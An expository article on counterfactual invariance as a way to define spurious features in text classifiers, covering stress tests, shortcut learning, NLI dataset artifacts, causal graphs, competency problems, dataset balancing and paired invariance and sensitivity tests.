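# Counterfactual invariance as a definition of spurious features

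## Stress tests, shortcuts and the causal notation

A predictive model is counterfactually invariant to a feature of its inputs if it gives the same output on an input and on what that input would have been had the feature been different. Researchers use counterfactual invariance to define a "spurious" feature, a term that otherwise rests on an analyst's sense that something in the data should not matter. Most of the work concerns text, where the input X is a document such as a review or a medical note. Y is the true label, Z is the feature that should not matter, and the predictor f is the trained model that guesses Y from X.

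A stress test is the informal version of counterfactual invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative. An analyst changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and runs the classifier again. The cuisine has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the meal, so the predicted sentiment should not change. If it does, the classifier depends on something the analyst thinks it should ignore. The term comes from engineering, where testers push a system beyond its normal operating capacity to find its weaknesses (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*).

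*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned such checks into a routine with a toolkit called CheckList. Its "invariance test" applies edits that preserve the label and counts a changed prediction as a failure. One such test swapped place names in tweets about airlines, such as Cuba for Canada. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% of cases, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed on 7.6% and 6.4%, although both scored above 92% on a standard sentiment benchmark.

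Those systems are old, but researchers still run tests of the same form on language models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) swaps the characters' names in 341 maths word problems and counts a "flip" when a model solves the original and fails the variant. That count misses some violations of invariance, since it leaves out wrong answers that become right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) changes incidental details in a simulated stock-trading task while keeping the decision and its trade-offs the same. Llama 3.3 70B had a violation rate of 0% under some company names and 88.7% under others.

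### Shortcuts

Models depend on spurious features because training favours any pattern that predicts the label, whatever the reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of cows in its training pictures.

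They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: the shape of the object, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between location and category.

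Nothing in the training data indicated that the network should classify by shape. The usual loss function for classification also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove the problem, because they contain the same systematic biases.

An ordinary test set will not expose a shortcut. Developers usually shuffle one dataset and hold back part of it, often a fifth, for testing. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on fake news and sarcasm detection, points out that the shortcut is then equally present in both parts. A high score therefore shows that the model found some rule that works on data of this kind, but not which rule.

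### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in text comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle the matter. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) gives the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

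MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is the dataset that appears most often in this literature. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It holds about 433,000 sentence pairs, with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The hypotheses come from 387 paid crowdworkers. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. For the test and development sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes decided the label.

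Under this procedure, a worker who needs a false sentence can easily write one by negating the premise, and in MNLI the word "never" is associated with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word appears as when it does not. They stress that this figure describes the dataset and does not establish that any given model relies on the word. To test for reliance, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the tested model's prediction changed. Nine of ten candidate cues passed this check for BERT and six for RoBERTa, though both models had trained on MNLI.

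Naik and colleagues had earlier taken the opposite approach and added a cue. They appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The clause is always true, so no label changes. The strongest of their six models dropped from 74.2% accuracy to 39.5%, where random guessing would score 33%. When they instead appended "and true is true", which contains no negation, the same model still fell to 47.2%. Most of the drop therefore came from the extra clause, and only the remaining 8 points or so can reflect the negation, which shows that an edit that seems to change one thing may change several.

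Newer models show related behaviour. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items. The seven large language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers set out to fool strong models. An eighth, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both. All eight models also kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its best-known cues. None of them could have seen either kind before, which counts against memorised test items as the explanation for the gap between MNLI and ANLI.

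### A small causal graph

Statistics from a dataset cannot alone determine which features a model should use. Pearl (2009) states in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. For instance, one cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing a symptom would cure the disease. To state such assumptions, researchers need a notation that ordinary probability lacks.

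A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a possible cause to its direct effect, with no loops. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a medical research centre trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis from doctors' notes pooled from several hospitals. The diagnosis Y affects the note X, because the doctor writes the note to record it. The hospital Z also affects the note, through house style and standard headers. The graph is Y → X ← Z, with a dashed line between Y and Z because some hospitals see the condition more often than others.

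An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into the variable and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In Pearl's do-operator notation, do(Z = z) means setting the hospital to z. The potential outcome X(z) is the note that would have been written had the hospital been z, with the diagnosis held fixed. For a patient at hospital A, X(A) is the note in the file, and X(B) is the note that doctors at hospital B would have written about the same case.

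Nobody can observe both X(z) and X(z′), the versions of the same text under two values of Z. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as a problem of missing data. A stress test uses an edited text as a substitute for the missing version and compares f(X(z)) with f(X(z′)). Swapping the name of a cuisine produces a tolerably good substitute, but it is much harder to rewrite a medical note as another hospital would have written it.

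### Confounding, colliders and selection

The dashed line between hospital and diagnosis may represent confounding, an association between two variables that comes from a common cause. For example, where patients live might affect both which hospital treats them and which illnesses they have. Suppose that 400 of 500 patients at hospital A have the condition, against 50 of 500 at hospital B, and that only hospital A opens its notes with a standard header. Within any single hospital, the header gives no information about who has the condition. Yet across both, the rule "header means condition" is right for 400 patients at A and 450 at B, or 85% of the total. Accuracy on a random test split will be roughly the same. At a third hospital, where every patient's notes have the header and one patient in ten has the condition, the rule is right 10% of the time.

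A collider is a variable that two others both affect, so two arrows meet in it. Veitch and colleagues use the example of film reviews, where the film's genre and the reviewer's rating both affect the text. If the comedian Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, then among reviews that mention him, those of comedies are more likely to have high ratings, even if genre and rating are unrelated across all films. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, conditioning on a collider (comparing only cases that share its value) can cause bias, whereas a confounder can cause bias if the analyst fails to condition on it.

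Selection produces associations in the same way. When inclusion in the dataset depends on both variables, inclusion is a collider, and analysing the dataset means conditioning on it. In another of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a training set covers only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high scores in the training data, even if genre and score are unrelated among films at large.

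A rule called d-separation uses these patterns to read independences off a graph. One lists every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether each path is blocked. This depends on the middle variable in each set of three consecutive variables along the path.

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable not conditioned on | Middle variable conditioned on |
|---|---|---|---|
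| Chain | location → hospital → header | open | blocked |
| Fork | hospital ← location → diagnosis | open | blocked |
| Collider | genre → mention of Sandler ← rating | blocked | open |

Conditioning on a descendant of a collider (a variable reached by following the arrows out of it) also opens the path. A path is blocked if any stretch of it is blocked. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given whatever the analyst conditioned on.

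In the hospital example, one path runs header ← hospital ← location → diagnosis. This path is open when nothing is held fixed, which is why the header predicted the diagnosis in the pooled data. Conditioning on the hospital blocks it. A second path runs through the clinical wording of the note, header ← hospital → wording ← diagnosis. The wording is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path. A classifier that reads the whole note conditions on the wording, so the header can help it interpret what the doctor wrote even if location plays no part.

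The rule gives the independences that a graph implies, but inferring the graph from independences in the data is less reliable. Wang and colleagues note that A → B → C and A ← B → C imply the same independence, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them on that basis. Independences can also arise by accident, when two effects cancel.

### One example and a whole population

The average effect of an intervention on a population can differ from its counterfactual effect on one example. Wang and colleagues borrow a case in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Across many flips, guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference to average winnings, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But on this flip, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

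A stress test that compares only averages can miss changes in individual predictions. Suppose an analyst changes Mexican to Indian in 1,000 reviews, and 100 predictions go from positive to negative while another 100 go from negative to positive. The total number of positive predictions is unchanged, so a comparison of averages would find no effect of cuisine, even though a word that should not matter changed the classifier's output on 200 reviews. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat equal distributions of predictions under do(Z = z) and do(Z = z′) as a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance, which requires the prediction for each example to stay the same. Counterfactual invariance is also harder to check, because it compares two versions of each text and only one is naturally observed.

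Few people would accept a hospital's header as evidence for a diagnosis. The word "never" in an MNLI hypothesis is a less clear-cut case, because negation often changes whether a sentence is true. Which features should a prediction ignore, and how can we tell whether it ignores them?

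## The definition of counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues define what it takes for a prediction to ignore a feature, and leave the choice of feature to the analyst. Under their definition, f is counterfactually invariant to Z when the following equation holds for every pair of values, z and z′, that Z can take:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

The intervention changes Z, and the text changes only as a result. In the hospital example, one imagines that a different hospital had treated the patient, and the header, abbreviations and section order follow from that.

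The equation does not include the true label Y. In an anticausal task such as the hospital one, where the label affects the text, changing Z leaves Y fixed because the graph has no arrow from Z to Y. In a causal task, where the text causes the label, Y may change with Z. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" might change the votes, but invariance to sentiment requires the same prediction for both. Invariance is not evidence of accuracy, since a predictor that returns the same answer for every text is invariant to every possible Z.

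The pairs include hospitals that contributed no notes to the training set. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only if their total probability is zero. If every possible note has positive probability, no exceptions are allowed, and a changed prediction on one note in a million breaks invariance. The equality is also exact, so a model that gives a probability of 0.81 for one version of a note and 0.80 for the other is not invariant. It would be invariant if f were defined as the final yes-or-no diagnosis and both probabilities led to "yes". Since trained models rarely meet this standard, Veitch and colleagues measure how often the predicted label flips between versions and how far the predicted probabilities move.

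### Leaving all else fixed

Veitch and colleagues describe X(z) as the result of setting Z to z while "leaving all else fixed". In causal terms, "all else" is everything that Z does not affect, and whatever Z does affect has to change with it. For example, changing "the waiter" to "the waitress" also means changing "he" to "she" in the next sentence. The analyst must therefore decide what Z affects before writing the edit.

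Suppose the review of "tasty Mexican food" also praises the tacos, and we change Z from Mexican to Indian. If Z is the restaurant's cuisine, the counterfactual review must also replace the tacos with an Indian dish, such as dosas. If Z is only the adjective, the review now describes Indian food but still praises the tacos. A classifier could be invariant to one of these features and not to the other.

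Feder and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an annotator converts a text from American to British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country affects what the text is about or only its spelling. If annotators decide by intuition, it is hard to say what robustness the edited texts can guarantee. For some features, even a fluent writer may be unable to produce a meaningful counterfactual. Their example is turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant.

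A value of Z can also be too vague to determine a single text. Causal inference assumes consistency, which requires each value of a treatment to give a single potential outcome. Feder and colleagues illustrate a violation with an online forum where users mark their posts with a male or female icon. If red and blue female icons attract different numbers of likes and nobody recorded the colour, "the likes this post would have had with a female icon" has no single value. Two doctors at hospital B would likewise write different notes about the same patient, so X(B) is a definite text only if the analyst also specifies who writes it.

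Other features consist of the same words that carry the meaning. One is word overlap, the share of a hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, which models often treat as a sign of entailment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", lowers the overlap but also changes the label to neutral. Changing "The actor" to "An actor" lowers the overlap and preserves the entailment, but few words have such close substitutes.

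Language models now write many of these edits, and they tend to change more than the instruction asks. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of texts and change nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too. They also had texts rewritten twice, the second time to restore the original sentiment. If only sentiment had changed, a model that scores the quality of responses should have given the twice-rewritten texts the same distribution of scores as the originals, but the distribution shifted. They consider some ambiguity unavoidable in any intervention and reduce it by wording the instruction more precisely. For example, "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" is more precise than "more helpful".

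Researchers know X(z) exactly only when they have built the mechanism that connects Z to the text. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues randomly chose one of two meaningless suffixes for each review and attached it to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". Swapping the suffixes gives the true counterfactual.

### The part of the text that Z does not affect

Intuitively, an invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that Z does not affect. Veitch and colleagues prove a lemma that f is counterfactually invariant exactly when f(X) is measurable with respect to this unaffected part of X, meaning that the unaffected part is enough to determine the prediction.

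The proof is easier to follow if we picture a folder for each patient that contains one version of the note for each hospital. The hospital determines which version we observe, but changing the hospital does not change the folder's contents.

If the whole folder determines the prediction, regardless of which sheet was chosen, then changing the hospital cannot change the prediction, so f is invariant. If the prediction also depends on which sheet was chosen, then some folder contains two sheets with different predictions, so f(X(z)) ≠ f(X(z′)) and f is not invariant. The invariant predictors are therefore those whose output the folder determines. A predictor's only input is the observed note, so the note must determine its output too. The unaffected part of X is the information that the note and the folder have in common.

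The lemma guarantees that this part exists if Z is discrete, meaning that its values are separate, like the hospitals in a list. If Z is continuous, like the patient's age, the folder would contain infinitely many versions, too many to list, and we would need a further guarantee that probabilities are well defined for all of them together. Veitch and colleagues note that a discrete Z is sufficient but not necessary.

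The unaffected part can be a property of the input rather than a stretch of text. If hospital A writes "anaemia" and hospital B writes "anemia", the spelling depends on the hospital, but the mention of the condition does not. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an arithmetical example. X is a random 0 or 1, plus 2 if Z = 1. Changing Z from 0 to 1 adds 2 to X, which changes X but not whether it is even. A predictor that uses only whether X is even is therefore invariant to Z, although Z affects its input.

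Such cases are fragile, because the predictor would no longer be invariant if changing Z had even a tiny probability of turning 0 into 3. Fawkes and Evans prove a general version of this for discrete variables. In almost all causal models with a given graph, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are almost always constants. "Almost all" refers to volume in the space of possible models, and does not show that exceptions are rare in practice. A hospital, for instance, may always follow its spelling rule. But the result means that a useful invariant predictor usually depends on which arrows are missing from the graph. In the hospital example, the analyst has to believe that some of the clinical wording would have been identical anywhere.

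### One text or a distribution

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use a weaker definition. They require only that the distribution of predictions be the same under every value of Z, among cases that share some observed facts W. Working out such a distribution takes three steps:

1. Abduction: keep only the cases compatible with W, such as women over 60 with a cough.
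2. Intervention: set Z to the chosen value for all of them, for example by sending them to hospital B.
3. Prediction: find the distribution of the predictor's output that results.

The analyst repeats this for hospital A and compares the two distributions. A trained predictor is a fixed function of its inputs, so the analyst can include it in this procedure by adding its output to the causal graph as another variable, with arrows only from the inputs. Quinzan and colleagues consider counterfactuals about single cases "too fine-grained" for their setting. Under further assumptions, researchers can also check the distributional condition in ordinary data. The distributional condition also suits language models because their answers vary from run to run. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask for roughly the same distribution of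 task-relevant behaviour across two versions of a prompt.

If every individual prediction stays the same, the distribution does too, whatever W contains. But the distribution can also stay the same when individual predictions change, as in the restaurant reviews, where equal numbers of predictions flipped each way. Fawkes and Evans give an extreme example with two independent fair coins, Z and U, each 0 or 1. The outcome is Y = Z XOR U, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Fawkes and Evans use Y for whichever variable they are testing, so here it can stand for a prediction.

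| U | Outcome if Z = 0 | Outcome if Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column has one 0 and one 1, so the prediction is 1 with probability one half whatever the value of Z. But the two predictions in each row differ, so changing Z always flips the prediction. Learning the actual value of Z does not reveal this effect, because Z carries no information about U.

Learning the outcome reveals that changing Z would have changed it. If Z = 0 and Y = 1, then U must be 1, so setting Z to 1 would have given 0. Fawkes and Evans prove that the two definitions agree whenever W includes the outcome. For a predictor, it is enough that W includes the whole input, since the input determines the output. The same result implies that counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, an older criterion for attributes such as race and sex.

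The choice between the definitions matters most to the people affected by the predictions. If a patient's predicted diagnosis depends on the hospital, it does not help that patient if another patient's prediction would change in the opposite direction.

### The label, the prediction and the analyst

Discussions of spurious features often conflate three claims, such as these about a director's name in a film review. The first is a claim about the world, that the reviewer's opinion, and therefore the label, would be the same if the review named someone else. The second is that changing the name would not change a particular classifier's prediction, which is counterfactual invariance. The third is that the prediction should not depend on the name, which is a judgement about what the classifier is for.

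The terminology adds to the confusion because Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses "counterfactually invariant" for a label that does not change when a feature is changed, whereas Veitch and colleagues use it for predictors. Veitch and colleagues point out that people base their intuitions about stress tests on how the true label behaves, although the tests measure only the predicted label.

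The label can depend on a feature that researchers call spurious. Joshi and colleagues compare two features that the literature describes as spurious, the director's name and the word "not" in natural language inference. Their premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so a predictor invariant to the word would get one of the two versions wrong. Researchers object here to a model that relies on "not" alone, and invariance is the wrong way to fix that.

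An analyst may also be happy for a model to use a feature that has no effect on the label. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, but neither of these affects the other, so statisticians would call their correlation spurious. Yet the correlation is stable, and a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

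The definition does not restrict the choice of Z. If an analyst let Z be the reviewer's opinion of the film, a sentiment classifier that met the definition would have to ignore sentiment, which is mathematically sound but makes the classifier useless. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a given dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement", and that using a film's genre to predict sentiment may or may not be reasonable. A website that wants to guess missing star ratings might accept the use of genre. A studio that wants to know whether audiences liked its comedies more than its horror films should not, because the classifier's predictions would partly reflect what it had learned about the genres.

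Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that very few based this judgement on causal definitions. The more common standards for whether a model should use a correlation were that it is relevant to the task, generalises to new data, would be used by a human, or does no social or ethical harm. These standards sometimes agree. For example, one model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token is irrelevant to the disease, its position would not help with diagnosis at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. But the standards can also conflict. The brightness of the night generalises well as a predictor of tides, although it is not directly relevant to them.

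Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge. Counterfactual invariance still requires it, but also requires an analyst to name the feature and state what it affects, so other people can dispute both.

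## Why correlation with the label does not decide the matter

An analyst could avoid disputes about causes by using a criterion that needs only counts from the data. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues propose calling a feature spurious if it carries any information about the label by itself. With two labels, for example, a feature is spurious unless each label has probability 1/2 given that feature. They call a task a "competency problem" if no feature is informative by itself. They mostly treat single words as the features, though they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They consider language understanding a competency problem, so in their view even the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious.

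Gardner and colleagues argue that meaning comes from the way words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, so a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. If the word appears mostly in positive reviews, that reflects how often reviewers use it, and a model that learns this pattern has learned nothing about how words form meanings. They accept that the correlation helps if the only goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but their criterion is meant for testing whether a machine understands language. It is clearly useful there because a model cannot beat chance on a competency problem by looking at one word at a time.

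Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model this by assuming that people reject certain examples when they collect data. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but that people who collect reviews discard half of the negative ones that contain it. Out of 200 reviews with the word, 100 positive and 50 negative ones remain, so 67% of the remaining reviews with the word are positive. In general, if people discard a share r of the negative reviews with the word, the proportion is 1/(2 − r). Collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back to 50%.

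More data does make the bias easier to detect. Their test computes a z-statistic, which measures how many standard errors separate the observed share p̂ from the expected share p₀ in n examples:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If a word occurs in 100 reviews and 55 are positive, its z-statistic is 1, which could easily be chance. If it occurs in 10,000 reviews and 5,500 are positive, its z-statistic is 10. The word is equally informative in both cases, so a high z-statistic can reflect a weak correlation in a large dataset.

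Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI, and found far more suspect words than earlier analyses had. "For" and "to" were the words most clearly associated with the neutral label, and "there" with entailment. To see whether models learn such associations, they gave single words to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. The average probability it gave to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for entailment than for the 50 with the lowest. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

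### A toy grammar

Eisenstein compares this criterion with the causal one in a toy grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences at random with known probabilities. Each sentence has a food, a verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not greasy". The verb and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it.

A parameter α, between −1 and 1, controls how strongly the foods and sentiments are correlated. Pizza with positive sentiment and sushi with negative sentiment each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1.

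| Food | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 40% | 10% |
| Sushi | 10% | 40% |

Of the 100 sentences, 50 mention pizza, and 80% of those are positive. Yet changing the food in a sentence, for example from "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious", does not change the sentiment. A predictor that labels every sentence correctly is therefore counterfactually invariant to the food, even though the food is correlated with the label. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, where α = −0.6, the rule "pizza means positive" would be right only 20% of the time.

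Two further parameters control negation. β₊ is the probability that a positive sentence uses a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious") rather than a negated verb and a negative adjective ("was not greasy"). β₋ is the probability that a negative sentence uses a plain verb ("was greasy") rather than a negated one ("was not delicious"). Half of all sentences are positive, which gives these shares:

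| Wording | Sentiment | Share of all sentences | Share if β₊ = β₋ = 1/2 | Share if β₊ = β₋ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | β₊/2 | 25% | 40% |
| was not greasy | positive | (1 − β₊)/2 | 25% | 10% |
| was greasy | negative | β₋/2 | 25% | 40% |
| was not delicious | negative | (1 − β₋)/2 | 25% | 10% |

When both parameters are 1/2, "was not" and "delicious" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, so both pass Gardner and colleagues' test. But adding or removing "not" always flips the sentiment, and so does swapping "delicious" for "greasy". Fawkes and Evans's two-coin example has the same structure, since one coin carries no information about the outcome but turning it over always changes the outcome.

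The food predicts the label but does not affect it. The negation and the adjective can affect the label even when they do not predict it, so neither criterion implies the other. In Eisenstein's account, a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation is not sufficient. He recommends concentrating on features that correlate with the label and do not affect it, such as the food.

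### Three sources of correlation

Correlations between words and sentiment can arise in the grammar in three ways:

- **Food and sentiment are confounded.** This happens whenever α is not 0, for instance because the reviewers like pizza.
- **Negation and sentiment are confounded.** This happens whenever β₊ and β₋ differ. If reviewers soften their criticism by writing "was not delicious" instead of "was greasy", negated verbs become a sign of a negative review.
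- **Negation is not frequent enough to cancel out the adjectives' usual meaning.** "Delicious" appears in a share β₊ of positive sentences and a share 1 − β₋ of negative ones. Unless these shares are equal, the adjective predicts the sentiment.

Removing one of these correlations can create another. Suppose that reviewers rarely use negation, so that β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9. "Was not" then doesn't help predict the label, but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. To remove the adjective's correlation with the label without changing the positive sentences, we would have to lower β₋ to 0.1, so that 90% of negative sentences read "was not delicious". But then 90% of the sentences with "was not" would be negative.

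All three correlations vanish only if α is exactly 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are exactly 1/2. To meet these conditions, real reviewers would have to negate half of their sentences, whatever their opinion. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that datasets that satisfy them all are "vanishingly rare". He also thinks Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to annotator bias. Reviewers who usually write "delicious" when they mean it produce the correlation without being biased in any reasonable sense.

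### Balancing the data

A common response to such correlations is to balance the dataset by adding or removing examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this with z-filtering, which builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z-statistics for each label among the examples kept so far, then rejects any new example that combines one of these features with its associated label.

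Wu and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-2, on SNLI to write new examples. The filter rejected about 85% of them, so they retrained the generator to produce fewer examples of the rejected kind. BERT models trained on the resulting data scored up to 13.3 percentage points higher on tests aimed at syntactic shortcuts, so partial balancing can help.

Some correlations survive z-filtering. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write hypotheses about sentences from company reports and earnings calls. The word "may" was associated with the neutral label (z-statistic 94.69). After z-filtering, "may" was no longer among the ten most suspect features. The most suspect feature was then a word overlap of more than one half between premise and hypothesis, which was associated with entailment (z-statistic 35.18).

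Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that this process can finish. Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the pairs without learning what "not" means. It would then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". If "amazing" is spurious because context can reverse its meaning, then "very good" is spurious for the same reason, and so are longer phrases.

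Balancing pairs of words as well, the obvious remedy, can destroy what the model should learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, the rule behind the coin example, where only the pair of inputs predicts the output. Balancing the pairs would mean giving each pair both outputs equally often, which would leave no function to learn. By the same argument, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation while keeping enough of the useful ones.

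Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether removing every correlation is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, so readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. This assumption is sometimes wrong, but it is a good one to rely on when the reader knows nothing else about the situation. A model could not learn it from a dataset in which gifts pleased people exactly half the time. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they see good reason to keep a model from learning.

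Schwartz and Stanovsky propose instead to leave the correlations in the data and teach models when those correlations fail, using more examples of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor. They also want models to be able to abstain or ask for more information. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing a prediction back to the input all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They acknowledge that one sentence cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show a classifier relying on a default when its confidence should have been low.

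### Domain knowledge

The toy grammar also shows why an analyst cannot find the spurious features by counting more carefully. With α at 0.6 and both β₊ and β₋ at 0.8, sentences with "pizza" are positive 80% of the time, and so are sentences with "delicious" (40 out of 50 in each case). Gardner and colleagues' criterion treats the two words alike. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know that "delicious" expresses an opinion and "pizza" names a food.

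This knowledge also suggests which correlation is more likely to fail elsewhere. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "delicious" as a complaint. Eisenstein argues more generally that how often words appear together tends to change from one kind of text to another, while their meanings are more stable.

An analyst can design a stress test without a complete causal model of a language, which nobody is likely to write down and Eisenstein does not ask for. It is enough to know, for example, that the sentiment of a film review should not change with the names of the actors, even if some actors appear mostly in good films. Researchers seldom state even this much. In Bell and Wang's extended survey of 287 papers, only 12 used a causal definition, and researchers who asked whether a correlation generalises to new data rarely specified which data.

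Causal knowledge does not settle every case either. Many researchers became interested in spurious correlations because negation words predicted the contradiction label in natural language inference, which troubled them more than a link between "delicious" and praise. Eisenstein admits that neither criterion explains this difference. In his grammar, the negated verb and the adjective both affect the sentiment, and both can be informative or uninformative, depending on β₊ and β₋. An analyst could balance the data to make negation uninformative, but could just as well do the same to the adjective.

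The intuition seems to be that "delicious" is about sentiment, whereas "not" only reverses whatever follows it. Eisenstein says that singling out negation requires a further principle, and he suggests looking for one in models that perform many tasks. In such models, we might prefer each feature to bear directly on only a few labels. "Delicious" would be evidence about sentiment and little else. "Not" can reverse the answer in almost any task, so it should not count as direct evidence for a particular label in any of them.

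## Pairing invariance with sensitivity

Since a predictor that gives every text the same answer passes every invariance test, researchers also test for counterfactual sensitivity. They edit the text so that its true label changes, then check that the prediction changes too.

Take the positive review "Tasty Mexican food". An invariance test changes it to "Tasty Indian food", which is still positive. A sensitivity test changes it to "Bland Mexican food", which is negative. Four simple predictors give four different pairs of results:

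| Predictor | Calls a review positive if | "Tasty Indian food" | "Bland Mexican food" | Invariance test | Sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (always) | positive | positive | pass | fail |
| Cue-only | the food is Mexican | negative | positive | fail | fail |
| Correct | the reviewer liked the food | positive | negative | pass | pass |
| Mixed | the reviewer liked it and it is Mexican | negative | negative | fail | pass |

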